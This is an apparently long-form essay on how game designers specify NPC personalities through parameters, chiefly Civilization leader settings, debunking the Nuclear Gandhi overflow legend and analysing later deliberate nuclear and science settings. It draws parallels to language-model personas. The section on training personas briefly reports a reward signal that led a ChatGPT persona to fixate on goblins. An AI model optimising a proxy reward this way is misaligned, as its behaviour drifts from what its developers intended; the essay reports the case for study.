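# Personality settings that went wrong in commercial games, and what they show about specifying personas for language-model agents

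## How game designers and AI developers write a personality

Many commercial video games give personalities to the characters that the computer controls, which are called non-player characters, or NPCs. In *Civilization*, a strategy series in which each player leads a nation through history, Napoleon is a dangerous neighbour, while Mansa Musa, the medieval ruler of Mali, mostly wants to get rich. In *The Sims 3*, a simulation of household life, a mean-spirited character picks on the others when the player isn't directing him. A trait is a lasting tendency that a designer wants an NPC to show. Designers normally implement a trait with at least one parameter, a named number in a program or data file that changes how the character behaves.

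Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do similar work. They want a model to keep to a persona, the traits and manner someone has told or trained it to display, and they specify it with sentences and training data instead of named numbers. In both fields, the resulting character has sometimes differed from the one its makers intended. Game developers have dealt with this problem for longer, and their settings are often simple enough for an outsider to check.

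### From a trait to an action

The leader settings of *Civilization IV* (2005) are stored in text files that players can edit. *Player Modeling in Civilization IV* (Spronck and den Teuling, 2010) lists the main settings for twelve leaders. Each leader has an aggression value from 1 to 5 and a set of "flavors", including culture, gold, growth, military, religion and science. A leader has either one flavor at 10, or one at 5 and another at 2, with the rest at zero. Alexander the Great has aggression 5, military 5 and growth 2, while Mansa Musa has aggression 1, gold 5 and religion 2. The fan site CivFanatics also documents two narrower settings from the files, a leader's readiness to build world wonders, from 0 to 50, and starting attitude towards everyone else, from −1 (unfriendly) to 2 (friendly).

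A number like this affects behavior only when a rule uses it. Another forum member explained the rule for flavors to Slobadog in *What does &lt;Flavors&gt; mean?*. Every technology and building has its own flavor values, which the program multiplies by the leader's values. It then adds the result to whatever else makes that option attractive. Game programmers call the general method utility scoring, in which the program scores each available action and uses the scores to choose.

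Suppose a leader in a game can build a library, a market or a barracks. The program scores each building by multiplying the leader's parameter, called the weight, by the yield, which is what the building would produce.

| Project | Yield | Her weight | Score | Score if her military weight is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library | 4 science | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Market | 5 gold | 3 | 15 | 15 |
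| Barracks | 6 military | 2 | 12 | 24 |

The program picks the option with the highest score, so she builds the library. If her military weight rises from 2 to 3, the barracks' score rises to 18, but she still builds the library and a player would see no change. If the weight rises to 4, the barracks wins with 24. Science is still her largest weight, and a designer reading the settings would still call her a scholar. She builds the barracks because the program multiplies each weight by the points a building yields, and a barracks yields more points than a library.

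People who modify *Civilization V* (2010) have run into this problem of scale. Contributors to the forum thread *What does modifying &lt;FLAVOR&gt; do?* disagree about how consistent the game's numbers are across categories. One reported that most flavors are fairly uniform, but that the values for nuclear weapons and spaceships have to reach 150 to 250 before the computer's behaviour really changes. A score of 20 therefore has meaning only in relation to the other scores. Horswill observes in *Utility systems* that designers often choose a flexible scoring system with many parameters and tune it until the decisions seem good.

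Always choosing the top-scoring option would make a leader predictable, so designers loosen the rule. Ed Beach, the lead gameplay programmer of *Civilization V*, described two ways to do this in an official podcast (*Podcast episode 8 in game AI*, transcript from 2K Greg). The game shifts every leader's flavors a little at the start, so France may turn to its navy in one match and not in the next. It also ranks what a leader could build or research. At high difficulty it almost always picks from the top of the list, while at low difficulty it also picks from further down. The same settings can therefore produce a less consistent character on an easy level than on a hard one.

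Other decisions depend on a threshold, and the program acts when some value crosses it. Suppose the invented leader declares war once her aggression, multiplied by the ratio of her army to her neighbour's, goes above 6. With aggression at 4, she attacks when her army is more than one and a half times the size of the other, and with aggression at 2, she waits until it is more than three times the size. One extra regiment can therefore be enough to make a friendly neighbour invade. The abstract of a conference talk on GDC Vault, *Improving AI Decision Modeling Through Utility Theory*, gives this abruptness as the reason to prefer scores to if/then rules, and the game developer Kevin Dill adds in *Dual-Utility Reasoning* that scores take better account of the details of a situation. But scores alone don't remove the jump, since the invented leader switched from library to barracks after a one-point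 change in military weight. If the program instead picked at random in proportion to the scores, she would choose the barracks about one time in four with a military weight of 2 and two times in five with a weight of 4, which is a much more gradual change.

In *The Sims 3*, a character can have up to five traits from a pool of 80, and each trait gives the character an extra motive. According to Richard Evans's *Representing Personality Traits as Conditionals*, a mean-spirited character has an added desire to undermine other people's self-worth. The designers tagged the actions that satisfy this desire, and the character seeks them out.

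In principle, a character's behaviour can be calculated from its settings, but inferring the settings from the behaviour is much harder. Spronck and den Teuling had six *Civilization IV* leaders fight automated duels, recorded almost 55,000 observations of the state of play, and trained a classifier to predict seven of each leader's values from data such as number of cities, wealth and military power. In new games between the same six leaders, the classifier did at least as well as always choosing the most common value, and substantially better for five of the seven values. On six other leaders, it did worse than that baseline for all seven.

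Interest in science was hard to detect even with the familiar leaders. Spronck and den Teuling suspect the cause was Tokugawa, the only one of the six with a strong interest in it. His science flavor is 5, but he refuses to make deals with other players, so his research goes badly and he needs the high number just to avoid falling far behind. His play therefore doesn't look like that of a leader who favors science. All the duels took place on tiny maps, and a better classifier might do better. Still, the result is a reason for players to be cautious about inferring a particular setting from a leader's odd behavior.

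### What a game opponent is for

In the games industry, "AI" means the code that runs the computer's characters. Dill (2013) argues in *What is Game AI?*, a textbook chapter, that its one purpose is to help create a particular experience for the player. His best example is the first *Warcraft* (1994). In its scenarios, the computer waited for a fixed time, then produced attackers just outside the player's view until the player's defences had almost collapsed. As a result, both good and bad players got a desperate battle that they narrowly won.

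Soren Johnson, a designer and programmer of *Civilization IV*, gave a talk called "Playing to Lose" at the 2008 Game Developers Conference. In his announcement of the talk, Johnson (2008) separated "good" AI, which is the player's opponent, from "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design, and asked, "Do we even want the AI to win?" *Playing to Lose*, the page where he later posted a reconstruction of the talk, puts *Civilization* somewhere between the two. One reason appears in *AI and Designers Discussion*, an e-mail exchange with other developers, where Johnson wrote that he did not want the computer's leaders to play as cutthroat a game as people do, ready to stab the player in the back whenever it suited them.

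Johnson did not think that charm could replace competence. In *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (2010), he discusses a complaint by the critic Tom Chick, who enjoyed *Empire: Total War* until he had mastered it and saw how weak the computer opponent was. It could not coordinate ships and soldiers well enough to invade by sea. Once players knew that, they could stop defending their coasts, and the game lost much of its strategy.

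Players also plan around a leader's character. Johnson told readers of Slashdot in 2005 that Mao might press the player to adopt State Property while Roosevelt would encourage Universal Suffrage, and that playing off such interests was a core part of the game's diplomacy. Players can only do this if they can recognize the leader's character. Evans requires a trait to have a distinct and obvious effect, so that a player does not have to keep a spreadsheet for days to discover that somebody is 11.3% ruder than average.

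A designer has to get at least two things right, how well a leader plays and whether it stays in character, and either can fail without the other. The invented scholar who builds a barracks instead of a library may well do better on a crowded map, but she is no longer acting like a scholar. A test that counts only victories would miss that problem. Tokugawa is nearly the reverse case, since his refusal to trade is in character but costs him research.

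### Two ways to give a language model a persona

The quickest way to give a language model a persona is to describe it in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. The prompt might tell the model to be a patient tutor who gives hints before answers, and the developer can change the persona by editing the text. Unlike an aggression setting of 4 out of 5 in a game, "patient" has no fixed place on a scale, and there is no table of weights to look up. The system prompt is also not the only influence on the reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the company's published rules for its models and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A persona in a system prompt has to work alongside all of these. This is also true for an LLM agent, a language model that takes a series of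 actions towards a goal rather than only answering, but an agent's persona can affect what it does as well as how it talks.

The other way is to train the persona into the model. Developers can show the model many examples of the replies they want and adjust its internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. Or they can let the model write its own replies and score them, using the score as a reward signal that makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Either way, the persona is spread over an enormous quantity of numbers, none of which has a label such as "playful". Rewards add a further risk because the model learns whatever raises the score, which only stands in for the trait. When OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, a reward signal meant to mark good answers also favoured metaphors about creatures, and the model began to mention goblins,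 according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company later removed that signal from training.

### Four labels for strange behaviour

When a character or a model behaves oddly, four explanations need keeping apart.

A **specification error** is a mismatch between the behaviour a designer meant and the behaviour that the written settings, rules or rewards call for or produce. If the designer of the invented leader wanted a scholar and set the military weight to 4, the barracks is a specification error, since the program calculated correctly from the wrong number. Evans reports that many bugs in *The Sims 3* came from actions whose tags promised to satisfy a motive but which didn't satisfy it, so the character kept repeating the same sequence. Such errors can start when designers and programmers misunderstand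 each other. Tara Teich, an AI programmer who took part in Johnson's e-mail exchange, described designers who ask for a feature and programmers who build something else, because designers think about the player's experience and programmers about how to implement the feature. Letting designers set the parameters themselves doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Johnson recalled that the *Spore* team tried something similar and gave it up because there were too many traps for designers to fall into.

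An **execution fault** is a failure in the running program when the personality settings are correct. The invented leader would have one if her military weight were 2, as intended, but the program built the barracks anyway because it had mixed up two entries in its list of scores. The two mistakes look identical to the player. Alex Hutchinson, then a creative director at EA Montreal, told the same group about focus tests in which players complained that the AI was bad on a level when the actual problem was a bad or missing animation.

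When the settings can be inspected, one can often tell a specification error from an execution error by working out on paper what behaviour the settings should produce. If the strange behaviour follows from the written numbers and rules, the error is in the specification; otherwise, something went wrong when the system ran. Some cases are harder to classify, such as the broken promises in *The Sims 3* that arose because an action failed partway or ran into a conflict that nobody had foreseen.

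A **deliberate design choice** is behaviour that the developers wanted, however odd it looks. Examples include the attackers in *Warcraft* who stop coming just before they win and a *Civilization* leader who passes up a profitable betrayal. Applying this label requires evidence of what the developers meant, preferably from the time, because an intended 10 and a mistyped 10 look the same in the settings.

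A **legend** is a story about a fault that the evidence contradicts or that nobody can trace to any evidence, such as the claim that an arithmetic bug turned Gandhi into a nuclear warmonger in the first *Civilization*. A real fault keeps its own label even if the popular explanation for it is wrong, and only the explanation is rejected.

Even careful players can invent such stories. Dill writes that as long as a character behaves more or less reasonably, players will supply reasons for its decisions, often far more complicated than anything in the program. He saw this with *Kohan 2*, a strategy game that reviewers praised for its AI. Its developers had let the computer cheat in two small ways. Every so often it could use hidden information to explore a spot where there was something worth finding, and it kept a rough count of enemy strength in areas it could not see. No reviewer noticed the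 cheating, and many of the intelligent behaviours they credited to the AI were side effects of it.

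## The Gandhi overflow, a personality bug that never existed

The most famous personality bug in strategy games concerns Mohandas Gandhi, who leads India in the first *Civilization* (1991). In the usual story, the designers gave every leader an aggression rating on a scale that went up to 10 or 12, and only Gandhi got the lowest possible rating, 1. When a civilization adopted democracy, the program subtracted 2 from its leader's rating, because democracies are peaceful. Gandhi's rating should have become −1, but the program couldn't store a negative number there, so the rating wrapped round to 255. This made him the most violent leader in the game by the time nuclear weapons were invented.

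The Gandhi bug almost certainly never existed. If it had, it would have been an execution fault, since the designers would have picked the right number and the running program would have corrupted it. Programmers call the mechanism integer underflow, in which a number falls below the smallest value its storage can hold and wraps round to the largest. (Many tellings call it an overflow, which strictly means the same error at the top of the range.) Such faults do occur in games. Sid Meier, the designer of *Civilization*, recalled in the Video Game History Foundation's *Ep. 8*, a podcast interview, that players of his earlier game *Railroad Tycoon* could overflow their bank balance.

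### Subtracting 2 from 1

A byte consists of eight binary digits, or bits, which can form 256 patterns. Honeychurch (2022) explains in *Nuclear Gandhi* that a programmer can use those patterns to represent the numbers 0 to 255, which makes the byte unsigned, or −128 to 127, which makes it signed.

| Step | Bits | Read as unsigned | Read as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 00000001 | 1 | 1 |
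| Subtract 1 | 00000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 again | 11111111 | 255 | −1 |

Subtracting 2 from 1 in a single byte produces eight 1 bits, whether the byte is signed or unsigned. As a signed number, those bits represent −1. Unsigned arithmetic on a byte works modulo 256, so the result is −1 + 256 = 255. The difference matters only when a later rule uses the result. If the rule is "build nuclear weapons when aggression is above 3", a leader would build them at 255 but not at −1.

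A signed byte can underflow too, but only below −128. If Gandhi's aggression started at 1 and fell by 2 each time he adopted democracy, he would have to adopt it 65 times to reach −129, which the byte would store as 127.

Some retellings got this arithmetic wrong. CPU's *Plantage : Nuclear Gandhi* (2019), a French programming column, subtracted 2 from 1 and got 254. In June 2020, Screen Rant gave the range of a byte as 0 to 256 and said the rating jumped to 256 before dropping to 255.

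A more serious problem is that the tellings disagree about what triggered the bug. In the version that the games blog Kotaku published in 2014 and Quartz reprinted, Gandhi's aggression rating falls when Gandhi himself adopts democracy. In *Why Gandhi is always a warmongering jerk in Civilization*, an article from November 2014, a civilization that adopts democracy lowers its opponents' aggression, so the player's own choice of government could trigger the bug. A poster on the CivFanatics forum wrote that the game added or subtracted a random amount instead. These would be three different bugs, in different pieces of code and triggered at different moments in a game, and someone who had found the fault in the program could have said which one it was.

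### Three levels of aggression

Brian Reynolds, the lead designer of *Civilization II*, knew the first game's code. When the journalist Chris Bratt asked him about the bug in 2019, Reynolds said that leaders had only three possible levels of aggression and that Gandhi shared the lowest with about a third of them. He also said that a leader with an aggression of 255 would have behaved exactly like one with an aggression of 3.

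Players who took the program apart found the same three-step scale. In *Modding Civilization I*, Gowron describes the data in CIV.EXE, the game's main program file, for version 475.01. Each of the 14 leaders has an entry with three "attitudes". The first is −1 for friendly, 0 for neutral and 1 for aggressive. The other two use the same values for expansion and for the choice between military and civilian priorities. A later contributor to the thread used Gowron's instructions to change the leaders' attitudes, which suggests that Gowron had read the table correctly. Civilization Wiki also gives each civilization three traits with three possible values. Reynolds's 3 is presumably the aggressive end of this scale, numbered from 1 instead of −1.

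So the scale of 10 or 12 is wrong, and Gandhi was one of four or five leaders, a third of the 14, who had the lowest rating on the real scale. If democracy had lowered that rating below the minimum, it would have done so for all of them, and players should have stories about the others too.

The way the program stores the attitude fits the legend even less well. Each attitude takes up two bytes, and Gowron tells modders to enter a negative attitude as FF FF, hexadecimal for sixteen binary ones, which is −1 as a signed number and 65,535 as an unsigned one. A negative number in this field is therefore intentional and marks a leader as friendly. If the program had treated the field as unsigned, every friendly leader would have started the game at 65,535, even without democracy. In a signed field, subtracting 2 for democracy would have moved a friendly leader from −1 to −3.

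In *SVE file format*, darkpanda maps the game's saved files and reads many other values as unsigned bytes, including the positions of units and the numbers that stand for city names. A wraparound is therefore possible elsewhere in *Civilization*, but the evidence is against one in this field.

If a rating of 255 had got in, its effect would have depended on the rule that used it. Quintillus, a player who defended the overflow theory in the forum thread *Warning on India*, sketched two possibilities. The program might check whether aggression is above some threshold before it builds a nuclear weapon, or it might multiply aggression by a constant to get the chance of declaring war. With a threshold of 3, a rating of 255 has the same effect as a rating of 4. With multiplication, 255 makes war 85 times as likely as a rating of 3 does, or certain. Quintillus was guessing at the code, but Reynolds,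 who had seen it, said that 255 would act like 3, which fits a threshold rule.

Gowron's table gives the format of the leaders' settings but not each leader's values, so it doesn't show Gandhi's settings in the 1991 program. Meier wrote in his memoir, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Civilization (computer game)*, that Gandhi's military aggressiveness "remained at 1 throughout the game". On Gowron's scale, a 1 would make Gandhi aggressive, but Meier was more likely using the legend's numbers or counting the levels from 1, as Reynolds did. The sequel, *Civilization II*, is easier to check because it keeps its leaders in a text file. Gandhi's attack setting there is −1, which the file defines as "rational", and Civilization Wiki's *Indian (Civ2)* also calls the Indian AI rational and perfectionist. It would be odd if he had been a warmonger one game earlier, but the direct evidence is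 two bytes in CIV.EXE, which anyone with a copy and a hex editor could look up.

### Did democracy change anything?

The story also depends on the subtraction, which Meier denies in his memoir. He writes that a civilization's form of government had no effect on its leader's aggression. This part of the refutation has the least independent support. Gowron and darkpanda located the data, but neither traces what the program does when a leader changes government. A developer of OpenCiv1, a project to reconstruct the game's code, wrote in *Most dangerous Civilizations / Biggest threat Leaders* that the computer opponents differ between revisions of the game, with version 5 the most aggressive. He thought some questions about how leaders' traits affect their play would be hard to answer definitively until the project was further along.

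Some indirect evidence comes from Alt+R, a key combination in the 1991 game that gives the leaders random traits. In *Randomized leaders, is it possible to mod the leaders traits?*, dark_pretender reports trying it and meeting an aggressive India. When he saved and reloaded the game, the traits went back to their stock values, so the saved file evidently doesn't keep them. Few people finish a game of *Civilization* in one sitting, and an overflowed rating would have disappeared in the same way whenever they reloaded, unless the program recalculated it from the current government.

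The timing also fits the overflow story poorly, because a civilization normally discovers democracy well before nuclear weapons. If democracy had sent Gandhi's aggression to 255, he should have attacked with muskets and cannon first, and players would remember him for that, but nearly all the stories are about nuclear weapons. Civilization Wiki adds, without giving a source, that India can't declare war while it is a democracy. If that is right, a democratic Gandhi could at most have used nuclear weapons in a war already under way.

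### How good are the witnesses?

Reynolds told Bratt that he was 99.99% certain the bug was "completely apocryphal", but he also said that he hadn't seen the code for about 20 years, so he may have misremembered how a variable was declared. He is less likely to have misremembered the number of aggression levels, which is a fairly basic fact about the game, and his account of it matches the disassembled program.

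Meier gave different answers at different times. In 2019 he told Bratt that he didn't know whether the bug was real. He rather liked the legend, and said he was reluctant to limit players' imaginations because so much of the original game took place there. That September he told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that such a bug was possible. In *Sid Meier's Memoir!*, published a year later, he denied it outright. He wrote, in a passage that GAMINGbible quotes, that this kind of bug comes from unsigned characters, which were "not something I used for the leader traits". He added that Reynolds hadn't used them in *Civilization II* either, that neither game had drawn complaints about Gandhi, and that the company had never issued a revision to fix him.

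Meier was vague again when the Video Game History Foundation interviewed him about the memoir. A host asked whether the story could be true after all, and Meier began to answer that anything was possible. He said the source code was probably still on his original development computer, but getting it off would take some work with a parallel port and a different kind of hard drive. He would "almost prefer to leave it a mystery". He also said the team hadn't been dealing with 16-bit integers at the time, although the finished program stores each of the leaders' attitudes in 16 bits. His co-author, Jennifer Lee Noonan, had researched the meme for the book, so the memoir's account does not rest only on Meier's memory.

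The specific claims in Meier's memoir seem to deserve more weight than how certain he sounds overall. His argument that unsigned characters are not the default in C, the language of the first game, is weaker than it sounds, because C lets each compiler decide whether an ordinary character variable is signed. His narrower statement, that he didn't use unsigned characters for leader traits, is consistent with Gowron's two-byte fields.

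stanworthdjh's *CIV FAQ* (1993) gives some support to his statement about complaints and revisions. Its two compilers drew on posts by many players on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and listed what changed in each of the first five versions. The fixes concern an advice screen that corrupted the map, a "tundra bug", the score display and a trick for disbanding a city, and none involves Gandhi. When the compilers suggest getting rid of a dangerous neighbour early, they name the Zulus, "the most militaristic civilization". The absence of a bug from a list of fixes can't prove that it didn't exist. Still, these players had noticed that the computer's triremes didn't sink at sea and that its caravans jumped straight to remote cities, and a pacifist who turned into the most aggressive leader in the game would also have been worth reporting.

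### From an unsourced edit to the lecture hall

The earliest known version of the overflow story dates from 17 July 2012, about 21 years after the game came out. A user called Tunafish added it that day to the *Civilization* page of TV Tropes, a wiki about the conventions of fiction and games, without giving any evidence. In November somebody added the same claim to Wikia, a host for fan-written encyclopedias. According to Meier's memoir, the story spread over the next two years, and whenever anyone doubted it, someone would link to a wiki as proof.

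By then, *Civilization V* (2010) had deliberately given Gandhi the highest settings for building and using nuclear weapons, and players had noticed. In 2014, a reposted comic about nuclear Gandhi started an online discussion, and ten days later Kotaku ran its article. The text that Quartz reprinted said that this was not "a case of myth becoming accepted fact". It then attributed Gandhi's behavior in the first game to the overflow and described the *Civilization V* settings as a tribute to it. The second claim was half right, since the settings are real, and a reader who checked them in the newer game's files would have had more reason to believe the first.

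Other sites copied the article, and lecturers at Harvard and elsewhere began using the story to explain integer overflow. It makes a good example because the arithmetic fits on one line and the result is funny. In October 2019, CPU used it to teach French-speaking programmers to check the result of a subtraction. CPU also claimed that testers had missed the bug and that the developers later kept it as a feature. An invented bug can illustrate the arithmetic just as well as a real one, but these students were taught that this one had really happened.

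The first serious challenge to the story came from Kevin Schultz, a marketing manager at Firaxis, the studio that now makes *Civilization*. On 18 June 2019 he asked on Twitter what would follow if the widely shared story were totally false. Bratt, a former Eurogamer columnist, took up the question. The publisher declined his interview request. Bruce Shelley, who had worked with Meier on the original game, only vaguely remembered "an issue with Gandhi" and referred him to Meier. Only Reynolds gave a definite answer. Bratt released his findings as a video on 31 July, three months before the French column and nearly a year before Screen Rant repeated the story as fact.

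After the memoir came out in September 2020, the wikis changed their wording. TV Tropes' *Trivia / Civilization* now classes the overflow as an urban legend and says that its first documented appearance was on TV Tropes itself. Civilization Wiki has put "allegedly" in front of it. But the corrections also contain errors. TV Tropes says that a hard cap prevents aggression from going below 1, but the game stores friendliness as −1. Honeychurch, whose article debunks the bug, reports Reynolds as saying that all leaders had the lowest aggression by default, but Reynolds had said that a third of them did.

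The legend has affected people's attempts to read the program. In *Editing Civ aggression development expansion*, octobertiger wanted to change the leaders' aggression with a hex editor. Having seen a "war-crazed" Gandhi, he concluded that the setting must run from 0 to 255. But he had also been using Alt+R, which can make Gandhi aggressive without any bug. Anyone who searched CIV.EXE for Gandhi's aggression as a single byte containing 1 would have been looking for the wrong thing.

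Some players have now heard the debunking as often as the story. Tijn (2026), in *How Civ 1 actually works*, presented the story to a retro-gaming forum in July 2026 as the greatest *Civilization* superstition of all. One person who replied had played the Amiga version when it was new and couldn't recall hearing the Gandhi myth then, though he had heard it later.

### Why people remembered a bug

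The story is partly true, because Gandhi did threaten players with nuclear weapons in the 1991 game Civilization and sometimes used them. Meier and Reynolds both tried to explain why the story lasted.

One reason is that all the leaders shared the same lines, as Meier points out in the memoir passages that Kotaku Australia quotes. Any leader with the bomb could tell the player that his words were backed by nuclear weapons, and Reynolds remembered that every leader became "pretty ornery" after acquiring them. The line is much more startling from Gandhi than from Genghis Khan, so players who had heard it from several leaders may well have remembered only him. Meier compares Gandhi with Abraham Lincoln, who probably wouldn't have used nuclear weapons on anyone in real life either, but whose readiness to do so in the game never became a joke.

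Meier adds that Gandhi's peacefulness could itself produce threats, because one of his main traits was to avoid war and deterrence was an effective way to do that. This is a little like Tokugawa in *Civilization IV*, whose high science setting did not make him look like a scholar. A player who hears a threat cannot easily tell whether the leader wants a war or is trying to prevent one.

The third reason is that India often got nuclear weapons early. Meier attributes this to its devotion to science, and says India could have the bomb while a player was still getting used to gunpowder. His account is plausible, but he gives no figures for how often this happened. In *Civilization II*, at least, Gandhi has no special preference for science. He is set to 0 on the scale from militaristic to civilized, which shifts the value a leader places on each technology. An Indian lead in that game would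 need another cause, perhaps developing a few cities well and staying out of wars.

Players remembered a real surprise, and years later somebody offered them a technical reason for it. But the expectation that Gandhi is aggressive can also convince players on its own. In *Warning on India*, the player timerover51 warned that Gandhi was highly aggressive in *Civilization III*, that changing the aggression setting made no difference, and that Meier had confirmed this was intentional. Another player replied that India's aggression in that game is the lowest possible, and suspected confirmation bias. timerover51 was not persuaded. He said that he rarely traded with the computer's leaders and that on some of his maps he gave India an island to itself. Other players pointed out that a leader who thinks badly of you is more likely to declare war, and that an isolated tribe keeps building soldiers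 it has no use for, so it may judge itself strong enough to attack when it meets its neighbours.

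## Trait values that did exactly what was written

In *Civilization V*, unlike in the 1991 game, Gandhi's preference for nuclear weapons is set in the game's data. Jon Shafer, the lead designer, gave him a 12 for both building and using them. The three next-highest leaders have 8, and most have between 4 and 6. Shafer said he did it as a joke, because he liked the idea of a politician who preached non-violent resistance secretly wanting to nuke his neighbours.

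Shafer's joke in these settings was about the historical Gandhi. Many articles instead describe the settings as a tribute to the overflow bug. Rappler, for example, reported that the developers found the original bug so funny that they kept the behaviour in every later game. But *Civilization V* came out about two years before the earliest known version of the overflow story.

### Is 12 off the scale?

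At the start of each match, the game randomly adjusts every leader's values by between −2 and +2. Rappler describes Gandhi's setting as 12 out of 10 and concludes that he always gets the maximum, since even an adjustment of −2 leaves him at 10. This conclusion assumes the scale stops at 10.

A personality flavor of 12 is high but probably within the game's allowed range. Pazyryk's list of the game's internal settings, *1392 Define rows (most not in GlobalDefines.xml) can be modified by SQL*, gives flavors a minimum of 0, a maximum of 20 and a default of 5, which the program uses when it finds no valid setting. Pazyryk warned that changing many of the entries might have no effect, so the list doesn't prove that the program applies these limits.

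There is a cap of 10 in Vox Populi, a fan-made overhaul of the game. Recursive, in *Vox Populi Diplomacy Guides*, explains that the mod makes the random adjustment first and then limits the result to between 1 and 10, so a 12 always ends up as 10. Recursive also warns players not to treat the guide as a description of the original game's diplomacy. The two caps give different results only for Gandhi:

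| Value in the file | After adjustment, maximum 20 | After adjustment, maximum 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 10 to 14 | always 10 |
| 8 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

In Vox Populi, each of the five possible adjustments has a 20% chance. If the original game works the same way, a leader with an 8 ties with Gandhi in only one match out of 25, when Gandhi gets −2 and the other leader gets +2. With a cap of 10, they would tie whenever the other leader got +2, which is one match in five. No leader with an 8 or less can overtake him in either case, so the popular claim about his rank is correct, even if the scale it gives is wrong.

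### Peaceful until the war starts

Gandhi is also one of the most peaceful leaders in *Civilization V*. The game uses separate numbers for a leader's readiness to go to war and his choice of weapons, so this doesn't contradict his nuclear settings. glider1, in *Ghandi and nuclear warfare*, noticed that Gandhi cares very little about winning or competing for wonders, which gives him fewer reasons to quarrel with anyone. But once a war has started, his reluctance to start one no longer protects the other side, and his nuclear settings of 12 make those weapons unusually attractive to him.

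This can mislead players. Suppose Gandhi fights the player in 10% of matches and uses nuclear weapons in 90% of those wars, while a more warlike leader fights in 50% of matches and uses them in 30% of those wars. Gandhi then launches a nuclear attack in 9% of matches and the other leader in 15%, but a player who has fought both will still remember Gandhi as much the worse of the two. The settings show only that Gandhi is more likely than other leaders to use nuclear weapons once he has them and is at war, not that he drops more of them overall, as Quartz reported.

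We know this was a deliberate design choice because Shafer explained it. The file alone would have left some doubt, since the 12 could be a typo for 2, a value that suits Gandhi far better. It would be odd to make the same typo in two settings, but someone could have copied one from the other.

### Peacekeeper and Nuke Happy

The developers of *Civilization VI* (2016) kept the joke but implemented it differently, through agendas, which are rules about what a leader tries to do and what the leader likes or dislikes in others. Each leader has one fixed agenda that reflects the leader's history and another that the game draws at random. Gandhi's fixed agenda, Peacekeeper, makes him befriend peaceful nations and denounce violent ones. His random agenda has a 70% chance of being Nuke Happy, which makes him build nuclear weapons, admire others who build them and look down on those who don't.

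Kotaku's *Gandhi Is Still An Asshole In Civilization VI* describes the result as frustrating and often hilarious. Gandhi may praise the player for building nuclear weapons on one turn and denounce the player for using them on the next. But the two agendas conflict less than their names suggest, because one concerns wars and the other concerns arsenals:

| What the player does | Effect of Peacekeeper on Gandhi's opinion | Effect of Nuke Happy |
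| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays peaceful without nuclear weapons | better | worse |
| Stays peaceful with nuclear weapons | better | better |
| Starts wars without nuclear weapons | worse | worse |
| Starts wars with nuclear weapons | worse | better |

A player who builds a large arsenal and never starts a war satisfies both agendas. This is deterrence, which is close to how Meier explained Gandhi's threats in the first game. The agendas conflict in the first and last rows, where the leader seems indecisive to the player.

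Gandhi's nuclear preference is clearly intentional, since somebody had to weight a random draw for it to come up 70% of the time. Other leaders have weighted draws too. Theodore Roosevelt, for instance, tends to get an agenda that favours forests and national parks. Some players still disliked Gandhi's preference, and thecrazyscot released a mod that removes it.

Gandhi's early wars are harder to classify. According to Kotaku, his Peacekeeper agenda stops him from declaring any war that would get him branded a warmonger. But a surprise attack early in the game carries little or no warmonger penalty, so he can attack his neighbours and still keep to his agenda. Some players reported that he invited them into a joint war and later denounced them for starting one. The agenda works as intended if the designers only wanted Gandhi to avoid blame for war, but it is a specification error if they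 wanted him to avoid war, because the rule they wrote concerns only the penalty. Design notes for Peacekeeper, or a test report marked acceptable, would settle the question.

### Science at 150

In 2021, *Civilization VI* players began to complain that the computer-controlled leaders had all become obsessed with science. Infixo, in *[NFP] AI crazy about Science*, traced the change to a line in the game data file Victories.xml that gave science a value of 150 from the Classical era onwards.

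These values are percentages added to the normal worth of a resource, as Infixo explained later in *[NFP] AI crazy about Science*. A value of 15 makes a resource worth 15% more to the computer, and −25 makes it worth 25% less. A value of 150 makes each point of science worth 2.5 times its normal amount. Some press reports got this wrong, including Werner's *Civilization 6's AI Became Hellbent on Science Due to Failed Update*, which said the value had gone up *to* 150%. That would make science worth only 1.5 times as much as normal. In the same list, food had 15, and gold and faith had 20. Values still apply in later eras, alongside new ones.

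The line applied to every leader, so it could outweigh the differences between them. In the invented game from earlier, a library yields 4 science and a market 5 gold. Suppose a merchant has a science weight of 3 and a gold weight of 4. Without any bonus, the library scores 12 and the market 20, so he builds the market. With the bonuses from Victories.xml, the library scores 12 × 2.5 = 30 and the market 20 × 1.2 = 24, so he builds a library like everyone else. If the science value had been 15, the library would have scored only 13.8, and he would still have built the market. The real program uses many more factors, but a large shared bonus has the same general effect.

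The program read this line correctly, but at release it had ignored the list of priorities because of the misspelling "YEILD", as Digital Trends' *A typo in 'Civilization VI' game code* describes.

Players noticed the effects. Infixo reported that the computer had almost stopped building Commercial Hubs, the districts that bring in gold, and no longer sent out large numbers of missionaries. Great artists and writers wandered around because there weren't enough Theater Squares to house their works. Other players saw leaders disband their armies and suspected that those leaders had gone bankrupt.

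The higher science value didn't make the computer win sooner. A player called MrRadar ran matches between computer leaders on the highest difficulty and reported the results in *[NFP] AI crazy about Science*. With science at 150, the leading civilizations produced about twice as much science as at 40, but they were poorer and had fewer troops. Roosevelt won the space race on turn 336, one turn later than the winner of the match at 40. After landing on the Moon, the leaders stopped working on the space race for about 30 turns because they researched other technologies before the one they needed next.

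MrRadar then cut the value to 15 and removed two other lines that made every leader favour science and theatre districts. The computer's armies recovered, and one leader won a diplomatic victory on turn 327. MrRadar played only one match with each setup and sometimes changed several lines at once, so a difference of a few turns means little. The doubling of science and the weaker armies are more convincing, since they follow from the setting and other players saw them too.

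### Tough but not believable

PCGamesN wrote in *Civilization 6's AI has been going mad for science* that the opponents no longer played believably, though they were still tough to beat. But one player on Infixo's thread said that human players still overtook the computer at around turn 100.

The complaint about believability concerned the leaders' characters, which players rely on when they deal with their neighbours. One player remembered matches where Alexander had less than 100 science and more than 1,000 military strength, while Seondeok, the queen of Korea, had more than 500 science. Such contrasts faded when every leader built the same districts.

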